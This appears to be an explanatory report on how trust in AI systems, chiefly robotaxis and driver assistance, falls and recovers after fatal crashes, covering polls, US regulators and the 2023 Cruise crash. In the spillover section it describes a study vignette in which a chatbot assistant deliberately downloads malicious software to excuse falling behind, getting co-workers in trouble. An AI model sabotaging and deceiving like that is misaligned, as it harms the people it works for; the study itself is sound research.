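# How public and institutional trust in AI systems recovers or collapses after a fatal incident

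## The kinds of trust at stake and the three outcomes

When an AI system plays a part in someone's death, the company that runs it, the authorities that license it and the people who live alongside it all have to decide how much to keep relying on it. Suppose a driverless taxi strikes and kills a pedestrian. Within hours, the company must decide whether to stop its other cars and what to tell the police, who will want the video. Within days, the company, a regulator or an independent investigator has to take charge of finding the cause. The remaining decisions are what to change in the car or the rules, and when the cars may carry passengers again. Each decision can win back some trust or lose more of it. Most of the evidence on how trust changes after a death comes from self-driving cars, though deaths linked to chatbots now raise the same questions.

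### Trust and whether a system deserves it

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system or an organisation that could do one harm. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) similarly defines trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Because trust is a willingness to take a risk, behaviour is an unreliable guide to it. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a manager would punish any betrayal, or when they have no alternative. A commuter whose only late ride home is a robotaxi may keep riding without trusting it, and a pedestrian who crosses in front of one never agreed to the risk. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Employees who know that their boss always punishes the bearer of bad news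 can predict his reaction, but they are unwilling to risk telling him.

Trustworthiness is how far a system or organisation deserves reliance, whatever people feel about it. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Overtrust exceeds trustworthiness, and undertrust falls short of it. Overtrust can help to cause a death. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) lists drivers' overtrust among the leading causes of early crashes, including a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Undertrust also puts people at risk, though less visibly, when they avoid a system that drives better than they do.

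People partly adjust their trust to how well a system performs. Ayoub and colleagues showed 42 American university students videos of a simulated automated car. One group first watched ten clips in which the car succeeded, and the other watched ten in which it failed. Both then watched further sets of twenty clips in which the car succeeded about 95, 80 or 70 percent of the time. The students' reported trust soon followed the car's accuracy, whichever clips they had seen first. But their decisions about taking over the controls still partly reflected those first clips. Students who had first seen successes agreed with the car more often, and students who had first seen failures were less ready to change a decision after watching what the car did. The students were in no danger, so the study barely involved trust as Mayer defines it. If the pattern holds after a real death, survey answers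 could recover well before behaviour does.

### What people base their trust on

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to beliefs about another party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means having the skills to perform well in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the person relying on it, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, so few outsiders would credit a firm with integrity for consistently pursuing profit at any cost. These beliefs vary in strength and can change independently, and serious doubt about any one of them can be enough to undermine trust.

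When a car fails to recognise a pedestrian in the dark, people lose trust in its ability, though perhaps only at night, because trust in ability is specific to each domain. If the company then gives the regulator an edited video, it damages trust in its integrity, which improving the car's night vision will not restore. If managers instead knew of the fault and kept the cars running because stopping would have cost money, the public has reason to doubt the company's benevolence, however good its engineers are.

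Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before either side has had much chance to judge the other's goodwill. They were writing about workplaces and left the proposition for others to test. But most residents know a robotaxi company about as well as a new employee knows the boss, through reputation and a few second-hand stories. So it is plausible that a suspicion of lying can harm a company more than the crash did.

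The theory fits machines awkwardly. Its definition covers a party that people perceive as acting with a will of its own, and any goodwill a car has is really that of the people who built it. Human-factors researchers often use a looser definition from Lee and See, which Ayoub and colleagues quote, in which trust is an attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. That definition works for a car, but it makes it even more important to ask whom or what people are trusting.

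### The machine, the operator and the regulator

Imagine a company called Larkway whose driverless taxi kills a cyclist in heavy rain. Larkway halts its fleet that night, gives investigators every recording and publishes its finding that the car's sensors lost the cyclist in the spray. Residents now trust the car less, with good reason. Many of them trust Larkway more than before, because it told them something that hurt its business. A month later a newspaper reveals that the state regulator had received two complaints about Larkway's cars in rain and filed them without acting. Trust in the regulator drops, although nothing about the car or the company has changed.

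Different facts would reverse the pattern. If the car did nothing wrong but Larkway trimmed the video before handing it over, the inquiry's findings would favor the machine but damage trust in the operator (the company that builds or runs the system). A regulator that spots the cut may gain trust. If pollsters asked only whether people trust self-driving cars, their results would combine all these effects into one number.

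Institutional trust is the trust that regulators, courts, insurers, cities and business partners place in an operator, as reflected in permits, contracts and insurance cover. It is distinct from the public's trust in those institutions, and it can differ from public opinion of the operator. An insurer with good claims data might renew Larkway's cover in the same week that a poll showed public opinion turning against the company.

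### Reform, ban, conflict, or nothing

A calibrated reform is a change in rules or design that addresses the cause of the death and is in proportion to the risk shown. Based on the finding about the cause, the change should have made this death less likely, and it should leave alone the systems without the fault. A rule that keeps Larkway's cars off the road in heavy rain until new sensors pass a test meets both conditions. Requiring brighter paint on every taxi fails the first condition, even if the rule is popular.

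A blanket ban prohibits a whole class of systems, including those that did not share the fault. Forbidding all driverless cars in the state because Larkway's sensors failed is a blanket ban. Taking every Larkway car off the road is severe, but it is not a blanket ban because it affects only one operator. Temporary stops are harder to classify. If a regulator halts every fleet for three weeks to find out which cars use the same sensors, and says what evidence will end the halt, it is still investigating how far the fault extends. The halt works as a ban if the regulator does not say what would end it.

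Polarized conflict is a lasting dispute in which people's views of the system follow group or party loyalty more than evidence. The dispute has polarized if, after investigators have reported, their findings have changed few people's opinions of the cars, and party still predicts those opinions better than knowledge of the findings does. Polarized conflict can exist alongside either of the other outcomes, because the public can be divided over whatever authorities do, whether they choose reform or a ban. For example, a legislature can pass a well-targeted reform that half the state regards as a surrender.

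Often, too, nothing changes, meaning that the software, permits and rules are the same after the death as before. Many deaths never become public controversies. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports on three fatal American crashes that came to light through redacted federal records, which list Tesla's driver assistance as engaged. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that five crashes into stopped vehicles had killed three people and injured 11 by the time federal regulators opened an investigation of openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. Leaving a system unchanged may be the right response when an inquiry finds that it did not contribute to the death, which is different from leaving it unchanged without examining it.

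For the same reason, recovered trust is not always good. People may return to a system because the story has left the headlines, or because they have heard that the company issued a recall, in which a manufacturer notifies owners of a defect and fixes it at its own expense. A recall does not prove that the fault is gone. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) that regulators have kept some investigations of automated vehicles open to find out whether the recall had fixed the defect. Many recalled vehicles are also never repaired. The completion rate for recalls of all kinds between 2010 and 2014 was 67 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Over-the-air software updates can reach more cars than garage repairs do, but installing an update does not show that the new software works.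 People who trust the system again before the fault is fixed are overtrusting it, and they are exposed to the original danger again.

### Who is driving

The usual scale of driving automation comes from the engineering body SAE International and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both. At all three levels the driver must watch the road throughout, which NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, summarizes as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3 the system drives in certain conditions, and the human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car drives itself within a limited area, and the people inside are passengers. A Level 5 car would drive itself everywhere, but no company has deployed one.

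Most of the cases involve two of these levels. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), are Level 2, even though their names may suggest more automation. Driverless systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, are Level 4. After a death involving driver assistance, people first argue about whether the driver or the system failed, because the driver was supposed to be supervising. Nobody inside a driverless car has that duty, so attention goes straight to the company operating it.

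### What the agencies can do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, but manufacturers certify their own cars and don't need the agency's approval before building them. NHTSA therefore uses much of its power after something has gone wrong. Since 2021, its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes in which automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. For driver assistance systems, they must report crashes in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag goes off, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report some crashes that cause only property damage.

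NHTSA can then open a defect investigation, which generally lasts between 4 and 18 months. If it finds a safety defect, it can compel a recall. Under the U.S. Code, the agency publishes an initial decision, hears from the manufacturer and other interested parties, and, if it makes a final finding of a defect, must order the company to notify owners and remedy the defect. It seldom issues such orders. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* describes one for air bag inflators that had ruptured in twelve known cases. Manufacturers usually recall vehicles themselves, sometimes because an investigation is under way. The federal standards are also written mostly for vehicles with a human driver. Rules on how automated cars should behave in traffic were still in development in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps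 in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a narrower job. It describes itself as an independent agency that determines the probable cause of accidents and issues safety recommendations. It chooses which road crashes to investigate, and it cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. A fatal crash in Texas in 2026 shows how its work differs from NHTSA's. The driver told police that the Tesla was on Autopilot. NTSB investigators found that the accelerator had been pressed all the way down, Global News reported in *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says* (2026). The driver faces a manslaughter charge. Campbell (2026) noted in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that NHTSA was examining the same crash separately. Evidence that a driver overrode the system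 may largely explain one crash, but it doesn't settle whether the car has a defect that requires a recall, which only NHTSA can order.

Neither federal body licenses a robotaxi service. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does, and it can withdraw an operator's permission to be on the road. Its April 2026 rules, set out in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it starts commercial service. Ordinary cars must cover at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe. According to Inside Global Tech, police can now send an operator a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the operator has 72 hours to respond.

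Between a warning and a suspension, the DMV can limit the size of a fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. Calibrated reform needs intermediate steps like these. The DMV can also still suspend or revoke a permit, and the older rules show that this doesn't require a crash. Section 227.42 of the California Code of Regulations let the department suspend a testing permit over an unreasonable risk to the public, which concerns ability, and section 228.20 let it suspend a commercial permit over misleading information in the application, which concerns integrity. The DMV's authority covers only California, however. By June 2025, 34 states had passed their own laws on automated vehicles, and Texas has since added new safety rules, which ABC13 Houston covered in *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

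### How much evidence there is

Deaths involving driverless cars are rare, whereas traffic crashes of all kinds killed about 39,345 people in the United States in 2024. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed inquiries, into the Tempe death and a low-speed shuttle crash in Las Vegas, and two open ones into Waymo cars, neither about a death. The deaths that do occur can also be poor tests of the technology. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a human-driven car hit him and threw him against a Waymo, as CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The most instructive case about disclosure is the 2023 crash in San Francisco involving a driverless taxi from the company Cruise, which the victim survived. It can show how an operator loses a regulator's trust, but a death might have made the public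 reaction harsher to an unknown degree.

Driver assistance has been linked to more deaths, and the data on its crashes are less complete. NHTSA warns that its crash reports are not statistically representative, since a maker whose cars transmit detailed data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. Companies do not have to report how far their vehicles travel, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone. Companies can also ask the agency to keep the written account of a crash confidential. In a January 2026 survey cited in Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, 89 percent of Americans said that companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving vehicles.

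Nearly all of these cases are also American. In the United States, one agency orders recalls, another investigates causes, and each state decides who may operate, so an operator can lose one authority's trust and keep the others'. The same death could well lead to a different outcome in a country where a single national body does all three jobs.

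## Measuring how far trust falls, spreads and returns

Pollsters began asking Americans about self-driving cars before the public had heard of anyone dying in one, so opinion can be compared before and after two early deaths. In May 2016, a man died in Florida in a Tesla running on Autopilot. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. Opinion changed a great deal after news of Herzberg's death, but had barely changed after news of the Florida crash.

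### The polls around two deaths

The consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed Americans around the start of June 2016, after the Florida crash but before news of it broke on June 30. It ran a similar online survey of more than 1,500 people in mid-July. Fortune reported that interest in self-driving had dropped by about three percentage points between the surveys, while awareness of the technology had risen by about ten, from 71–76 percent to 81–85 percent. The Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 1,500 people in the United States, Germany and China, also in July, and concluded that opinion had not changed significantly in a year. About 48 percent of its American respondents said they would try a fully self-driving car, slightly fewer than in August 2015, while the figure in China had risen.

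AAA, the American motoring association, has a longer series. It asks drivers whether they would trust a fully self-driving vehicle to take them for a ride, would be afraid to get in, or are unsure. In early 2017, 78 percent were afraid, the same share as a year before (Fortune, 2017), so any rise in fear after the Florida crash no longer showed in the survey. By December 2017, the share had fallen to 63 percent. Korosec (2018), in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars*, reported AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers would trust such a car than a year earlier.

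In April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death in Tempe, AAA polled just over 1,000 adults. Among drivers, 73 percent were afraid of self-driving cars, 20 percent would trust one and 7 percent were unsure. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fear rose most among millennial drivers, from 49 to 64 percent. AAA also asked about people outside the car, as Herzberg was, and 63 percent of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling on a road they shared with self-driving vehicles.

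The polling company Morning Consult asked adults twice in 2018 whether self-driving cars were safer or less safe than human drivers. Between January 11 and 16, 33 percent of 2,201 adults said safer and 36 percent said less safe. Between March 29 and April 1, 27 percent of 2,202 adults said safer and 50 percent said less safe. *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) describes this as a net swing of 20 points, from −3 to −23. The net figure is the "safer" share minus the "less safe" share, so it counts a person who switches from "safer" to "less safe" twice. The "less safe" share grew by 14 points, while the "safer" share fell by 6 and the share who chose neither fell by 8.

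### Changes too large for luck

Any sample misses the population's true figure, and the difference between two polls includes the error from each. The standard error is the typical size of that combined error. It equals √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people polled. For AAA's shares of 0.63 and 0.73, with about 1,000 people in each wave, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the ten-point rise is nearly five standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap of two or more standard errors about one time in twenty, and it almost never produces a gap of five.

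AlixPartners' three-point fall in interest is much weaker evidence than Morning Consult's swing, which is about eight standard errors. If each AlixPartners wave had 1,500 people and about half were interested, the standard error of the change is 1.8 points, so the fall is only 1.6 standard errors. The rise in awareness is more than six standard errors. So there is good evidence that more people had heard of self-driving cars after the Florida crash, but only weak evidence that fewer wanted one.

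These calculations treat each poll as a simple random sample, which overstates their precision. AAA's 2025 poll covered 888 adults, and Kelley Blue Book gives its margin of error as 4.4 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.3 points, so the poll was only about as precise as a simple random sample of 500 people. Applying the same loss of precision to the 2018 polls reduces the rise after Tempe to 3.6 standard errors, which is still very unlikely to be chance, and AlixPartners' fall to 1.2.

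A change in survey results can be too large to be due to chance and still have little to do with a death. Fear of self-driving cars in AAA's surveys fell 15 points during 2017, with no single obvious cause. That was a larger change than the rise after Herzberg's death in 2018. Attributing the whole rise to the crash means assuming, despite the previous year's drop, that opinion would otherwise have held steady.

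Both polls were also taken after a second fatal crash. On March 23, 2018, five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X hit a highway median near Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Tesla announced on March 30, the second day of Morning Consult's fieldwork, that Autopilot had been on. Sixty percent of Morning Consult's respondents had seen, read or heard at least something about the Uber crash, and 40 percent about the Tesla one. Both polls therefore measured the combined effect of two deaths and everything else in the news since the winter. A poll taken between March 18 and March 23 could have isolated the effect of the Uber crash. Comparing people who knew of only one crash would help a little, but people who follow car news closely probably already had different views of self-driving cars from people who don't.

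### How long the fear lasted

AAA kept asking the question in later years. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, Teslarati (2024), InsideEVs and Kelley Blue Book have together reported most of the results.

| AAA wave | Afraid to ride | Would trust | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | – | Fortune |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | Korosec |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | Korosec |
| 2019 | 71% | – | *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* |
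| 2021 | 54% | – | Teslarati |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | Teslarati, Kelley Blue Book |
| 2023 | 68% | – | Teslarati |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | Teslarati, Kelley Blue Book |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | InsideEVs |

Recovery on the fear measure took between one and three years. Fear had hardly eased a year after the Tempe crash, but by 2021 it was nine points below its level before the crash. The figures don't show why. People may have forgotten, been reassured by something, or had other worries in 2021.

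The recovery didn't last, either. Fear rose 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 waves, more than it had after the Tempe crash. AAA published the 2023 figure that March, months before the Cruise crash in San Francisco, so that crash cannot explain the rise. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said the organisation had not expected such a steep decline in trust, according to Teslarati. The fall in fear from 66 to 61 percent in 2025 is only about 1.6 standard errors if the 2024 wave had a similar size and precision, so it may not be a real improvement.

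If trust means willingness to rely on a self-driving car, the "would trust" column shows no recovery by 2025. Between April 2018 and 2025, the share of people who were afraid fell by 12 points, but the share who would trust the car also fell, from 20 to 13 percent. The "unsure" share rose from 7 to 26 percent. Some of that rise could come from a change in how AAA's pollsters offered the option, since people pick "unsure" more readily when they can see it on a screen. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that many Americans stopped being afraid without becoming willing to ride.

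AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports similar results from yearly surveys of about 2,000 drivers, who first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. Over those years, drivers came to trust Level 4 and Level 5 cars less to prevent crashes, and grew less comfortable with the idea of a fully automated taxi, bus or car of their own. They grew more comfortable with automated trains and came to trust Level 2 driver assistance more, although it is the kind of automation that investigators have linked to more deaths.

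The Foundation also followed 316 drivers who answered both in 2019 or 2020 and in 2024 or 2025. Of those who first said they would be most comfortable owning a Level 4 or Level 5 car, 57 percent later chose a lower level. About half of those who started at Level 0 or Level 1 moved up. People who start at the top of a scale can only move down, so at least part of the decline is ordinary drift toward the middle rather than disillusion.

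The latest surveys don't settle the matter. In October, Broderick (2026) reported in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans may be warming to the cars. But in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 citizens, 61 percent said a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 11 percent chose a driverless one. Just after the Tempe crash, 27 percent had sided with driverless cars in a Morning Consult survey, though it asked a different question. People can also expect the technology without wanting it. Gizmodo reported a Gallup finding that 31 percent of Americans thought driverless cars would be common within five years, up from 19 percent in 2018, but only 19 percent thought they were likely to own or lease one in the next twenty years.

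Comparing answers to differently worded questions can easily mislead. In May 2017, between the AAA surveys that found 78 and then 63 percent afraid, 56 percent of Americans said they would not want to ride in a driverless car if they had the chance, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?", and 71 percent answered "not too" or "not at all". The difference between 56 and 71 percent does not measure lost trust, because a person can be curious enough to want a ride and still expect to be uncomfortable.

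### Rides taken

Meanwhile, more people are riding in robotaxis. In November, shortly after Waymo suspended its freeway trips, Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company was providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. With robotaxis, behaviour seems to be changing before opinion. The order was reversed in the video experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, where students' reported trust caught up with the car's performance before their behaviour did.

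Ride totals are a poor gauge of public trust, though, because a few frequent customers can take many of the trips. The totals also depend on how many cars the company runs. If cars are scarce, a death could deter one would-be passenger in ten without reducing the number of rides. After the crash that would have been most informative, there were no rides to count because Uber halted its self-driving operations in all four cities where it had them.

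People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 40 percent of riders would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, against 5 percent of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed 8,567 adults for *America meets the self-driving car* and found that 7 percent had ridden in one. Of those riders, 72 percent would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of non-riders.

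Some of that gap must be selection, because nervous people don't book robotaxis. Batur and Pendyala's riders were also younger, richer and more educated than average, as were the people most comfortable with the cars. But even if riding caused the whole gap, a 51-point gain in comfort among seven percent of the population would raise the national figure by less than four points. Ridership can therefore climb for years while national polls barely change. And because so few people have ridden, most of those who hear about the next death will have no ride of their own to weigh against it.

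Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to say they trusted AI-powered transportation to be more reliable, or that they would cross a road more readily if the approaching car was driving itself. But they were no less likely to want communities to have a say in how AI is used on the roads, or to want a way to take manual control.

Living in a city with robotaxis does not seem to build trust the way riding in one does. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, between February and May 2026. Only 5 percent had used a driverless taxi in the past year, while 28 percent had used Uber or Lyft. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 9 percent considered the cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. Yet 23 percent considered them safe from harassment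 or crime, compared with 17 percent for rides with a human driver, and the difference was wider among women. Residents evidently judge the risk of a crash separately from the risk of harassment or crime, and a fatal crash would bear on the risk for which the cars already rate worst.

National surveys have produced conflicting results on regional differences. Neiss (2026) surveyed 666 adults in April and found people in the West more comfortable with the idea of a driverless ride. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found no significant regional difference in the level of automation drivers preferred, and Pew Research Center found that few people in any region were comfortable. The West is also a poor proxy for robotaxi cities, since it includes Montana as well as San Francisco. San Franciscans may have liked new technology before Waymo arrived, so a fair test would poll the same cities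 before and after a service opened. Wariness also doesn't depend on the deaths having happened close to home. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy.

### From one car to all of them

AAA and Morning Consult asked about self-driving cars in general, so their polls after the Tempe crash recorded distrust of a whole class of vehicles, most of which had nothing to do with Uber. This is spillover, the spread of distrust from the system involved in a death to other systems or operators. Because of spillover, a careful company can lose customers and permits over a careless company's crash.

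Spillover is reasonable when companies rely on the same kind of sensor or train their safety drivers in the same way, because a death involving one company's car is then fair evidence about the others. It becomes a mistake when it reaches systems that don't share the fault. In 2018 this was most likely to happen between Uber's test car, which was meant to drive itself while an employee watched, and Tesla's Autopilot, which customers were already using as driver assistance. Amitai Bin-Nun, then at an energy-policy group that supported self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that in the public's mind it was "all often just lumped together". His view fits a later AAA finding, reported in Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, that 22 percent of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive a car without any supervision. But drivers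 who had watched the AAA Foundation's video changed their views of Level 2 and Level 4 in opposite directions, so people can keep the two apart once the difference is explained.

Experiments can isolate spillover better than polls because the researcher decides who hears about the failure. In 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, more than 3,000 online participants in total read about an AI system or a human official making wrong decisions in government programmes such as welfare, then judged another AI or another official with similar duties. They held an AI's failure against the next AI more than they held an official's failure against the next official. Longoni and colleagues called this effect algorithmic transference.

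Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked whether the same happens with moral judgments. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and its co-workers got into trouble for the disruption. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing happened. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various bad things, and did the same for chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group.

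The sabotage raised the group's rating for bad behaviour from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. Averaged over both kinds, the group's rating moved a little under half as far as the culprit's own. The measure of effect size is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the sabotage accounts for after setting aside the experiment's other factors. It was a substantial 0.13 for the group's expected bad behaviour, 0.06 for its expected good behaviour and 0.02 for how much moral concern it deserved. The bad-behaviour rating rose slightly more for chatbots than for humans, but a difference of that size could easily be luck (p = 0.07), so this experiment did not reproduce the gap that Longoni and colleagues found.

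The second experiment, with 684 people, weakened the link between the culprit and the group by naming the assistant Ezal and asking participants to rate "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". Ezal's sabotage still lowered ratings of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but it no longer lowered ratings of humans when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are, as they tend to with any group they don't belong to. Participants in this experiment judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human, so the double standard applied only to the group.

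Together, the experiments suggest that when one AI system fails, people readily lose trust in others. This loss of trust spreads further than it does after a human failure when the group is broad, but for a narrow group, such as personal assistants, people also generalise about humans.

### Why one accident can weigh so much

The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known account of why trust falls faster than it rises. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he had 103 college students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in it. The bad items lowered trust more than the good items raised it. Slovic argued that bad events are definite and visible, while good management mostly consists of nothing happening. He added that people give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable, and that distrust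 persists because distrustful people avoid experiences that might change their minds. The last point fits robotaxis well, since frightened people don't take the uneventful rides that seem to reassure others.

Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that the alarm an accident causes depends partly on what people think it signals. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little lasting alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm, because people take it as a sign of how dangerous the system is and what may come next.

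A short calculation connects the two ideas. Suppose a resident thinks the cars run by Larkway, the imaginary robotaxi company, are equally likely to kill one person per 100 million miles or ten. The cars then kill someone in their first 10 million miles. The chance of exactly one death by then is 37 percent if the cars are the dangerous kind and 9 percent if they are the safe kind, so the resident should now be about 80 percent sure they are dangerous. The cars would have to cover nearly 16 million more miles without a death to bring the resident back to even odds. Even without bias, trust falls in a day and takes millions of miles to return, because deaths are rare and one death is much stronger evidence than one safe mile. Ordinary cars have been driven billions of miles, so one more death would not noticeably change the resident's estimate of how dangerous they are.

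Later studies have qualified Slovic's asymmetry. Poortinga and Pidgeon, in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), gave 396 people in Britain good and bad news about genetically modified food. Bad news again had the larger effect overall. But people with firm opinions read each item in line with what they already thought, and since most Britons disliked the food, that alone would make bad news seem more powerful on average. Only people without a clear view gave bad news extra weight simply because it was bad. White and Eiser, in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (2005), found that the asymmetry also depends on how specific the news is and how risky people already think the hazard is. So a crash may reduce trust in a driverless-car company mostly among the undecided, who by AAA's count are now a quarter of American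 drivers. The company's admirers may lose very little trust, and its opponents even less because they had none to lose.

The polls only partly fit the asymmetry between losing trust and building it. Fear rose ten points in the four months around the Tempe crash and took at least a year to come down. But in 2017 it had fallen 15 points in less than a year without any dramatic good news, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust is always slow to build.

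The signal idea does not easily explain the reaction to the 2016 Florida crash. It was the first widely reported death in a car on Autopilot, and the technology was unfamiliar, so by Slovic's reasoning it should have caused more alarm than it did. Renn and colleagues (1992) compared 128 hazardous events and found that public reaction depended more on how many people had been exposed to the danger than on how many were hurt or killed. This may explain why the Florida crash caused less alarm than Herzberg's death. The Florida driver had bought the car and was supposed to be supervising it, so people without a Tesla could feel safe, whereas Herzberg was crossing a road, which everyone does. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact, and two deaths are too few to test it. Any accident can be called a strong signal once people have reacted strongly, so the idea is useful only if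 someone can use it to predict which deaths will alarm people.

### From office software to a death

In the spillover experiments, Manoli and colleagues randomly assigned people to read about sabotage or about an ordinary day. A second crash or a change in the news could explain a shift in the polls, but not the difference between these groups. The experiments show that a single bad act by one AI is enough to lower opinions of other AIs.

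It's unclear whether a fatal crash would lower people's opinion of other AI systems in the way the office chatbot did. The chatbot meant to do harm, which gives people a reason to think worse of its morals, whereas a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has no intent. Longoni and colleagues' cases of wrong decisions are closer to a crash because they didn't involve intent to harm, though nobody died in those either. The severity of a death might strengthen the effect, as people in one vignette experiment blamed a self-driving car more when the victim died than when the victim survived. Participants in the office experiments also rated the morals of AI systems without having to decide whether to get into one, and people can think badly of chatbots but still use them every day.

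The stories also don't mention a company that made Ezal, so readers could only disapprove of Ezal and of AIs. After a real crash, the public hears a brand name within hours, and people may direct some of their distrust at the operator instead of the whole technology. They may not do so if they can't tell one operator from another. Neither AAA nor Morning Consult asked about Uber and its competitors separately in the 2018 questions, so we can't tell from the polls which happened.

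An experiment that takes a few minutes also cannot show how long the effect lasts. Participants answered straight after reading, when a story has the most influence. Morning Consult's April 2018 poll has a milder form of the same weakness, since it began eleven days after Herzberg's death, with both crashes still in the news. To learn how far distrust spreads and when it fades, a pollster would have to start before a fatal incident and question the same people several times over a year or more, about named companies as well as the technology.

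## The first days of disclosure in the Cruise and Dallas crashes

In the first days after a crash, the operator usually knows more than anyone else because its car recorded what happened, so regulators and reporters depend on what the company tells them. Two crashes that began alike show how much an operator can lose by leaving something out. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, and in Dallas on August 7, 2026, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the person towards an empty robotaxi. The San Francisco victim survived with serious injuries, and the Dallas victim died. Yet regulators suspended and fined the San Francisco operator, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), while police in Dallas said nobody was at fault.

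### What the Cruise car did

Cruise filed reports from two investigations of the San Francisco crash with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car.

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman crossing against the signal paused in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, then fled. She landed in the next lane in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath.

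Exponent traced the second movement to the software misjudging where she was. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side collision and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map kept the software from detecting this. It stopped only because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the system treated as a fault. Otherwise it could have gone on for up to 100 feet, looking for a place to pull over.

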